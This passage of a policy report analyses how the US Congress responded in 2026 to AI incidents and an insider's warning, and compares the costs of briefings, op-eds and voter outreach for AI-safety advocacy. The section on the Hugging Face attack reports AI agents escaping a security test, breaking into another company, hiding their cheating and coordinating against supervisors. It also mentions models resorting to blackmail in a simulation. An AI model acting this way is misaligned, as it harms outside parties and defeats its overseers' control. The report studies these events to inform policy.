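Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed about what to do. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom wanted something softer. They also disagreed about some uses of AI. Sixty-five per cent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Fewer than 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, including only about 43 Democrats, so small differences mean little, but these gaps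 are large.

Jacobson and colleagues also wrote four case studies of AI laws. The first covers a 2019 Idaho bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a rule that the public could inspect how it worked. The bill passed unanimously. It also had help from the bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the software.

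In 2019, Illinois passed a law, supported by both Democrats and Republicans, that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed requiring some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, and a small group of Republicans voted against the proposal.

Colorado is the most useful comparison, because it considered two AI bills in consecutive years. In 2021, a bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights groups over racial discrimination. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. In 2022, six academics testified for a bill on facial recognition, and only two industry witnesses testified against it. Although the bill was fairly strict, some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

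The four cases suggest that a bill keeps support from both parties more easily if it addresses a new problem, calls for openness and has academics as its public advocates. Catastrophic risk has some of these advantages, since it is a new problem not associated with either party and many of its best-known advocates are scientists. But a ban on superintelligence is very far from soft regulation, so rules that make companies disclose their tests or admit outside evaluators may be a better first request to Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules can hide deeper disagreement, so advocates shouldn't assume that legislators who vote for disclosure will later vote for strict limits.

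This evidence has limits too. All five bills became law, so the study can't show how partisanship affects bills that fail. None of the five dealt with catastrophe, and companies' lobbying has become better organised since then.

The midterm elections made the problem more pressing. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, so people like Ansari may find it easier to get hearings. But President Trump still has to sign any federal law unless two-thirds of both houses override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their own area even as they voted for Republican candidates, so some conservative voters distrust the industry. If Republican legislators respond mainly to politically engaged Republicans, as the state study implies, a few hundred letters from those voters could matter more than thousands from people who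 would never vote for them. Nobody has tested this for AI, but an experiment would be fairly cheap.

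## AI incidents and insider warnings in the US Congress in 2026

Within three days in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI in response to a warning from a researcher who had just left Anthropic. The warning came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company. Advocates had spent years seeking this much attention through articles, briefings and letters. Research on focusing events helps explain why an incident can draw such attention within days, and why new laws often don't follow.

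### Why some events change the agenda

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist who studies disasters, defined it more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes his definition. The event has to be sudden and fairly rare, and has to cause harm or reveal that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

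*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. These events could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and groups often tried to spread or contain attention to an issue.

Groups with a ready proposal have an advantage because they can say at once that it would have prevented the harm. The conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) says that people who want change try to attach an existing idea to the event while the public is alarmed, and their opponents try to delay action until people start thinking about the costs. Anthony Downs had likewise argued in 1972 that "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to waning interest as people realise what solving it would involve.

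The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues found that a single event rarely opens a policy window, and that windows open after several events have revealed the same problem.

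### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hundreds of agents turned out to have taken part. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to help them complete their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors.

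The attack fits most of Birkland's definition because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow. But nobody died, the direct victim was a technology company, and there were no pictures like those of oil-covered wildlife in Alaska, which Birkland thinks helped the spill get attention.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that six other members from both parties were proposing independent security audits for the most powerful models. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, was led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response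 to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Lieu and Moran probably had much of their bill ready before the disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its detailed rules. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned their operator at least $500 million in a year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

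Obernolte and Trahan's bill grew out of a draft they had published in June. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had also proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such testing. In Kingdon's terms, these members already had solutions, and the disclosure gave them a problem that other people could see.

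On 3 September, Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. OpenAI released its new model, Astra, the same day.

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees backed him up. According to Common Dreams, one of them, Samuel Marks, said developers carried on anyway because they had commercial incentives and believed they were racing less responsible companies.

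Members of Congress responded the next day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal regulator. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said on a television talk show, "This is scary stuff." Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack and sent it 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel dealing only with AI.

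Cruz was also negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader. It would have required developers to have their models tested for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. People close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). This is the most direct evidence that an insider's warning led to work on a law, but the sources are anonymous and may have preferred to describe the bill as a response to the week's biggest story.

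Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a briefing the following week. The speakers were due to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing took place in private, so outsiders can't tell whether Hinton changed anyone's mind. The members who accepted were probably already more worried about AI than those who stayed away.

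That same week, the Future of Life Institute held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon and the head of the country's main trade union federation among the scheduled speakers. An event with so many prominent speakers takes more than a week to organise. Birkland's work suggests that groups that benefit from an incident would be prepared in this way.

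On 15 September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they said that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

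### Attention without a decision

Party leaders moved much more slowly than these members. When Coxon posted his warning, the House was due to meet for only four more days before the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but nothing broader on AI. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut" by 16 September. Congress then left to campaign without passing any law to regulate AI.

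Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety department. AP considered the bill unlikely to pass, since Congress had failed to agree on much milder rules.

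President Trump had rejected the idea the day before, telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." But he may not have been answering Sanders's argument. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that Trump seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning, because he was proposing "super intelligence" as a better name for AI in general.

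On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Safety advocates had wanted outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the senators' negotiations were stuck. The accord therefore can't have caused the stalemate, although it may have made the stalemate easier for Republicans to accept.

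The elections changed who would set the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

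In November House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth most senior post, and he asked for a vote on the kill switch before the old Congress ended. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs and which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and repeated his demand for a ban (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

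Attention had therefore not faded by early December, but it had spread to other issues. Much of the November news about AI in Congress concerned a spy scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which led members of both parties to demand tighter limits on chip sales to China.

Congress could still pass laws during these weeks, but its one major decision affecting AI will probably make it easier to build data centres. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for a bill to speed up permits for energy and construction projects, including data centres, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The Senate had already passed it. The bill also makes large technology companies help pay for the power grid, which would please many of the voters worried about their electricity bills.

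Members also have reasons to resist that are unrelated to whether they believe Coxon. Gallego's idea of a select committee had wide support, but incoming committee chairs lobbied against it because it would take work away from them. At least 105 members had household investments in AI or the companies that supply it, according to an analysis by the news site Sludge, described in Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. Some of those members support strict rules, so it's unclear how much the investments influence them.

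### Counting the response

DeLeo and colleagues measured the congressional agenda by counting mentions of diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of what members say on the floor. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI in 2026. A weekly count of "superintelligence" and "Hugging Face" from January to December would be easy to produce and would show whether attention jumped before July, in July or in September.

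The table covers six prominent bills and proposals on the safety of advanced AI, but leaves out several others, including Warner's and Khanna's. Bills and proposals are easier to count than hearings, and counting hearings would be less useful because Congress was away for most of the autumn.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | First public | Link to events | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
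| AI evaluation programme (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 2025 | Older than both; sponsors later cited rogue agents | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Hugging Face | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 2026, after a June draft | Followed Hugging Face by days | Trahan is rewriting it |
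| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 3 September 2026 | Hugging Face | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | 9 September 2026 | Hugging Face | Sponsors announced it in September |
| Bill on catastrophic risk | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | 10 September 2026 | Coxon | Talks stalled |

All six except the ban have sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the agreement behind it was already weakening. Trahan wanted to let states keep stricter laws, and Obernolte had not accepted her changes.

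Three of the proposals became public in the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's post, and two in the two days after the post. These numbers are too small to compare rates. The Stop Rogue AI Act, one of the later two, was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and its sponsors very likely began writing it before Coxon's post. The larger change in September was that more members spoke up.

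### Incidents, insiders or preparation

Advocates could draw different lessons from this record, depending on why members of Congress responded. The incidents may have prompted them to respond, in which case articles and briefings mattered little. Coxon's credibility as an insider may have persuaded them. Or earlier articles and briefings may have prepared them to respond when something happened.

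If incidents prompted Congress to act, proposals should have quickly followed the July disclosure and cited it, and members with no previous interest in AI should have joined in. Four of the five new proposals in the table did cite the Hugging Face attack or follow it within days. But most of the members who acted in July already worked on AI, and newcomers did not join in large numbers until September, perhaps partly because Congress is usually away in August.

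Coxon's credibility may explain the reaction in Congress. Members seem to have responded to his post even though it reported no new attack, and similar warnings from outsiders seem to have achieved less. Luna and Gallego, who had not been known for warnings about superintelligence, spoke up within days. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That can't be true of the Senate, which held three private AI briefings for all senators and nine forums with experts in 2023, but it may be true of many House members.

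Coxon was not the first insider to warn Congress and the public. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked a fortune to criticise OpenAI in 2024, and Hinton had left Google the year before. Neither prompted a response on this scale. Coxon's post differed mainly in its timing. It came after an attack that members had already heard about and five days after the release of Astra. Kingdon thought a symbol catches on when it reinforces something people already vaguely sense. The attack may have made Coxon believable, and in his post he explained to members what the attack might mean. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass safety legislation, and an election was two months away, so his post can't have caused everything that happened that week.

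If preparation mattered, the most active members should have had a record on the subject before July. An online post written before the attack, *what washington says about agi*, provides an imperfect way to check. It used Anthropic's Claude to research every member's public statements on AI, then another model to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The search found substantial quotations for all but 151 members, and the post named 21 who took AGI seriously. About 14 of these were at least somewhat concerned about safety, and the rest mostly wanted to beat China.

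Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran were among the 14. They make up 5 of the 13 lead sponsors in the table, or 38 per cent, while the 21 members on the list make up about 4 per cent of Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal may owe their place partly to the bill they had already introduced. Without that bill, the figure is 3 out of 11, or 27 per cent, which is still much higher than expected by chance. The scores are noisy and the choice of six proposals is debatable, but neither problem is likely to explain so large a gap.

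Some members had also publicly discussed loss of control well before the attack. At an earlier House hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligent system that others would then have to contain, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In April 2026, researchers on a panel told Sanders that autonomous agents posed the greatest risk of losing control, according to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026). That account is an AI-written summary, so its details need checking against the video. If it is right, Sanders heard a warning about this kind of failure less than three months before OpenAI disclosed one.

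This shows that the leading members were prepared, but not that advocates had prepared them. Lieu has a degree in computer science. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who pushed for the select committee, used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. They might have reached the same views without any briefing from a campaign group. ControlAI had briefed only 18 members of Congress by May 2026. It could compare how soon those members spoke about the attack with how soon others from the same parties and committees did, though the sample is small and the members chose to attend the briefings.

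Preparation seems to best explain the July bills, because their sponsors were already interested and had probably done much of the drafting. Coxon's post best explains why so many other members joined them in September, though it would probably have achieved much less without the attack. The July bills are the more useful example for someone deciding what to do before the next incident, because an advocate can help a member have a good bill ready but can't arrange for a researcher to resign at the right moment.

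### A senior Democrat who disagreed

The top Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Moran, who had helped write the kill switch bill, responded to the panic by saying that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudence.

One anonymous comment can't show how common this reaction was, and members who privately thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to say so that week. The senior Democrat still wanted Congress to understand AI better, and supported a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn so much about AI. An advocate could have won this lawmaker's vote for a committee without mentioning extinction, and might have lost it by insisting on a date for extinction.

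## Comparing the routes by cost, reach and effect

An advocate with a fixed budget has to choose between briefings, articles and outreach to voters, and comparing them requires a common unit. One option is to count additional lawmakers who act, meaning those who sign a statement, sponsor a bill or vote for it and would not otherwise have done so:

additional lawmakers who act = lawmakers approached × share reached × (share who act after contact − share who would have acted anyway)

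Dividing the total cost by that number gives the cost per additional lawmaker. Comparing routes this way is fair only if "acting" means the same thing for each, because a signature is much easier to get than a vote. Every lawmaker also counts equally in this figure, although one committee chair may matter more than dozens of backbenchers.

### A hundred briefings

Suppose an organisation briefs 100 lawmakers and half of them then take a public position, which is close to ControlAI's rate in Britain. If none of the 100 would have done so without a briefing, the briefings added 50 supporters. If 25 would have, the briefings added 25, and if 45 would have, they added only 5. The organisation can list 50 supporters in all three cases, so that total doesn't show how many of them the briefings added.

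According to lgonza, about three British advisers held more than 160 meetings in 16 months, or roughly 40 a year each. If an adviser costs $160,000 a year including overheads (a guess, not ControlAI's figure), each briefing costs $4,000 and 100 cost $400,000. That comes to $8,000 per additional lawmaker if the 100 briefings yield 50, $16,000 if they yield 25, and $80,000 if they yield 5.

Costs also vary by country. ControlAI's one adviser in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, at a cost of $1,200 each, assuming the same salary. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 people met 18 members of Congress in nine months. That is about $8,000 per member, though the team also briefed staff at more than 90 offices.

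Zelizer's experiment on veterans' bills suggests a cost near the top of the range, since 100 of his briefings would have produced about five additional cosponsors. A short statement is easier to support than a bill, so ControlAI probably does better, but nobody knows how much better.

The share who would have acted anyway may also be rising. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, cites a tracker of statements by members of Congress. By mid-2026, 40 members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. An organisation that briefed members who had not yet spoken publicly on these topics in January, then counted how many had done so by December, could credit itself with many statements it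 did not cause, although briefings may explain some of the growth.

### An article read by a hundred lawmakers

Suppose 100 lawmakers read an op-ed, and 15 more of them agree with it than would have otherwise. That figure is between the 12 points that Coppock and colleagues found for elites and the 20 they found for the public. If half of the effect fades within ten days, an increase of 7 or 8 lawmakers remains. These figures already exclude lawmakers who would have agreed anyway, because the experiment compared readers with a control group.

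A lawmaker can agree with an article without acting on it, and nobody has measured how many persuaded readers go on to act. The table uses three guesses for that number and a cost of $25,000 for the article, the top of the going rate for ghost-writing and placing an op-ed.

| Route and assumed cost | Unmeasured assumption | Additional lawmakers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 briefings, $400,000 | None would have acted anyway | 50 | $8,000 |
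| 100 briefings, $400,000 | 25% would have acted anyway | 25 | $16,000 |
| 100 briefings, $400,000 | 45% would have acted anyway | 5 | $80,000 |
| Article with 100 lawmakers as readers, $25,000 | Everyone it persuades acts | 7.5 | $3,300 |
| Article with 100 lawmakers as readers, $25,000 | One in 5 acts | 1.5 | $16,700 |
| Article with 100 lawmakers as readers, $25,000 | One in 20 acts | 0.4 | $66,700 |

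If 25 per cent of the briefed lawmakers would have acted anyway, the article is cheaper if more than about 21 per cent of the lawmakers it persuades go on to act. If 45 per cent would have acted anyway, the threshold is about 4 per cent. So anyone who claims that articles are cheaper than briefings, or the reverse, is guessing one of these shares.

A hundred is also a generous estimate of how many lawmakers read one op-ed. If only ten read it, each additional lawmaker costs at least $33,000, even if everyone it persuades acts. That is about twice the middle figure for briefings.

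Articles are harder to scale up too. The best case in the table gives 7 or 8 lawmakers, and spending $400,000 on 16 articles would not give 16 times as many, because the same people would read several of them. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) makes a similar point about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who wrote the paper, admire the book, but its authors can't publish one every week, whereas ControlAI can hire another adviser. An article still makes sense for someone who writes well, has no budget and doesn't mind working unpaid.

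The cost of emails from voters is harder to estimate. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000, according to lgonza, and these won an estimated five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Sending them costs ControlAI almost nothing, but building a mailing list of about 50,000 people in Britain cost money. Videos can't be included in the table because the published estimates cover only minutes watched.

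### When one route depends on another

An advocate can't add up the rows for different routes to find their total effect, because the same lawmaker may appear in more than one row. If a lawmaker reads an op-ed, accepts a briefing because of it and then signs a statement, the op-ed's writer and the organisation that gave the briefing can each claim credit for that lawmaker.

Adding can also give too low a total. Miotti and colleagues say that most of the lawmakers they met had never heard of the 2023 expert statement on extinction, so it can hardly have influenced them before the meeting. Yet they say it has helped their briefings greatly. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this could work for four groups of 100 lawmakers:

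| | No expert statement exists | The expert statement exists |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 5 act | 6 act |
| Briefing | 15 act | 40 act |

The statement alone adds one lawmaker and a briefing alone adds ten, but together they add 35, which is 24 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 24 lawmakers act only because a campaigner had the statement to show them, so dividing the credit between the statement and the briefing is arbitrary. A donor who judged the statement by what lawmakers did in the month it came out would have credited it with one lawmaker, although it adds 25 when combined with a briefing.

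Research can help in the same way. In all his presentations, Segerie shows policymakers an experiment in which AI models in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. Meetings also lead to articles. The British press covered New Clause 12, which ControlAI helped draft, and an adviser can take that coverage to the next briefing.

Preparation and incidents also depend on each other. The sponsors of the July 2026 bills had been working on AI before the attack on Hugging Face gave them an opening, and such openings are less useful to people who aren't ready. Segerie says CeSIA made mistakes and moved too slowly earlier that year, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, got governments' attention. Officials he met took cyberattacks more seriously, but their concern mostly went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype.

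### Green-Lowe's case for moving money to advocacy

Much of the money for AI policy goes to research rather than to any of these routes. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, thinks this is a mistake. By his count, which Segerie cites, US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

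Green-Lowe (2025) writes in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that executives who release a dangerous model early gain much of the profit and glory but bear little of the harm. He argues that researchers already understand this incentive problem well and that solving it takes political effort. His main request is a modest requirement that companies check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model.

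He estimates that his group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025. He weighs these costs against a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths. At a conservative $1 million per life, that chance is worth $1 trillion.

The calculation is less persuasive than it looks because the 0.1 per cent is an assumption. An opponent who thinks the law would raise the risk by 0.1 per cent can use the same arithmetic to show that it does $1 trillion of harm. The calculation does show that compliance costs are a weak objection to a law that reduces the risk at all.

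Green-Lowe also rejects waiting until policymakers understand the technology better. He says waiting used to be sensible, but AI will probably change even faster in future, so a law passed later would go out of date just as quickly. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the introduction to his series of posts, he says researchers have left a list of "orphaned" policies that nobody has worked out in detail or championed. He partly blames the major funders, saying most of their staff are academic researchers who don't see the value of advocacy.

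Green-Lowe had an interest in this conclusion, since he began the series with an appeal for donations. He explained that traditional donors had refused and that his group would close in 30 days without more money. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* later announced its closure. Segerie, who admired the group's work, says he doesn't know why funders turned it down and that they may have had good reasons. They might have doubted this group rather than advocacy in general.

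According to Green-Lowe, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy saw no consensus in 2021 on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding it up would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thinks it was no longer reasonable by 2025 to be tentative about most of them.

Segerie wants at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. On Green-Lowe's count, about 73 of the 202.5 researchers would have to become advocates to reach equal numbers, and about 138 to reach three advocates per researcher. But the ratio depends on who counts as an advocate. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, counts writing policy recommendations as advocacy in *AI safety advocacy*, and by that definition many of Green-Lowe's researchers would be advocates. It also found that almost every British organisation it spoke to wanted more advocacy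 aimed at the public.

### The case for research first

A badly written law can be worse than none. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that poorly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval before sale could burden research without making AI safe, and could shut out smaller companies that can't afford to comply. The paper still supports working with governments, and calls for research on how to make current proposals work and for closer cooperation between researchers and policymakers.

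The details of a law matter. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the attack that made it famous. A reader of Segerie's essay also worried that existing safety tests could become useless for future systems that keep learning after release. A company could test such a model in March and be running a different one by June, so a law that relied on the March test would give false reassurance. Segerie accepted that continual learning would probably break many of today's tests, but answered that governments will find out when tests stop working only if they require companies to run them.

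Green-Lowe has a good answer to the concern about small companies. A million-dollar audit won't drive out anyone who can spend a billion on training, though this defence fails if a law also covers much smaller developers. His answer to the concern about outdated rules is weaker. His group's draft bill relied partly on a threshold for how much computing power a company had used, and would have set up an office to revise it as AI changed, but the office's staff would still need research to decide on a new threshold.

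Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, fears that acting too early will lock in bad policy. Segerie thinks they disagree mainly because Ball considers catastrophe much less likely, and says that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a flawed law. That doesn't fully answer Ball, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should be especially worried about a law that treats a weak test as proof of safety, since such a law could make stricter rules harder to pass later.

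Raising awareness without a concrete proposal can also backfire. Segerie cites the researcher Richard Ngo, who worries that people alarmed about AI may race to build it themselves, as some did when they founded OpenAI. Segerie thinks this danger is smaller now that advocates have specific laws to ask for, which is to the credit of the people who wrote the proposals, many of them researchers.

Advocates might also do better to improve their argument before spending more on spreading it. If officials have heard the case and found it unconvincing, repeating it to more of them won't help much. Britain hosted the "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but the 2025 summit in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit", and JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends responding with better arguments for why safety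 policy matters.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. One reader told Green-Lowe that solving the technical problem of AI safety was more promising than trying to out-lobby the industry, because companies would willingly adopt a cheap solution. Green-Lowe agreed, and said he wanted to move money only from governance research.

Green-Lowe and Segerie both wrote before the attack on Hugging Face became public. By the end of September 2026, Congress had several bills before it, and nearly all its members must have known about the warnings. No bill had a majority, and neither a first briefing about extinction nor another general paper on governance would do much to build one. The case for briefings is probably still strong in countries whose politicians have paid less attention to AI.

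### Backlash

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that a premature campaign can strengthen the opposition. His example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Policymakers elsewhere could conclude that if even California rejected such a bill, the case for it must be weak. Green-Lowe concedes this but sees no better alternative, because people would doubt advocates who warned of disaster for years and never proposed a law. California still passed a milder law the year after the veto.

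Green-Lowe thinks advocates can mostly avoid partisan backlash. He says about four hours of training is enough to stop people at work from making comparisons with climate change and Covid. He also says groups should hire from both parties and support only bills with sponsors from both.

One reader disagreed that vocabulary was the problem. Advocates had taken fairly technical proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them in its executive order on AI, and the reader thought this alone was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe replied that the mistake was seeking an order that only one party supported. Others doubted that Republican opposition would last, and one defended the order for making safety tests more visible.

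The record since then supports part of Green-Lowe's advice. Five of the six prominent proposals on advanced AI in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, so Republicans had not rejected the subject entirely. None of the five had become law by early December, so bipartisan sponsorship is not enough to get a bill enacted.

### Frank warnings and moderate requests

Advocates also disagree about what to tell policymakers. Miotti and colleagues think advocates should talk only about extinction. They argue that a ban on superintelligence would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, so officials will be tempted by half-measures unless they understand that survival is at stake. Miotti and colleagues also think that making people vaguely dislike AI doesn't help and can do harm. They say that experts who signed one statement years ago and have said little since don't impress politicians,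 who assume that people who expected everyone to die would keep talking about it.

Segerie mostly agrees, and gives examples of advocates holding back. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA refused to sign it, but had removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, a decision Segerie now regrets.

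He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "superintelligence" in only 15. A reader used an AI model to search for the idea instead of particular words, and found that 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie replied that only about ten of them framed it as a threat to humanity's existence.

One argument for moderation is that it helps organisations get access to policymakers. Segerie admits that international institutions invite CeSIA partly because it doesn't look like a campaign group, and he doesn't always begin a first meeting with extinction. He suggests that different organisations should do the inside and outside work. This seems sensible, as long as some of the insiders still raise extinction themselves.

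There is also some evidence that bluntness works poorly on the public. A policy advocate who commented on Segerie's essay described an experiment by the research group Social Change Lab, which involved about 3,500 people and covered eleven possible harms from AI. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Another reader had convinced one person by describing terrorists who use AI to make a virus, but couldn't name anyone who had persuaded a political operative by describing superintelligence. ControlAI's British results suggest that bluntness can work, since about half of the politicians it briefed signed a statement that mentions extinction. But those politicians had just spent 45 minutes with someone who could answer their questions, an opportunity that readers of a short text don't have.

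Even advocates of frankness disagree about how much one meeting can do. Miotti and colleagues say that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. Segerie expects almost nothing from one meeting, citing a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Both could be right if a politician will readily sign a statement after one meeting but needs several before taking a political risk. In that case, the $4,000 listed in the table for a briefing would pay for only the first of the meetings needed to persuade a politician to take that risk.

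### What $50 million would buy

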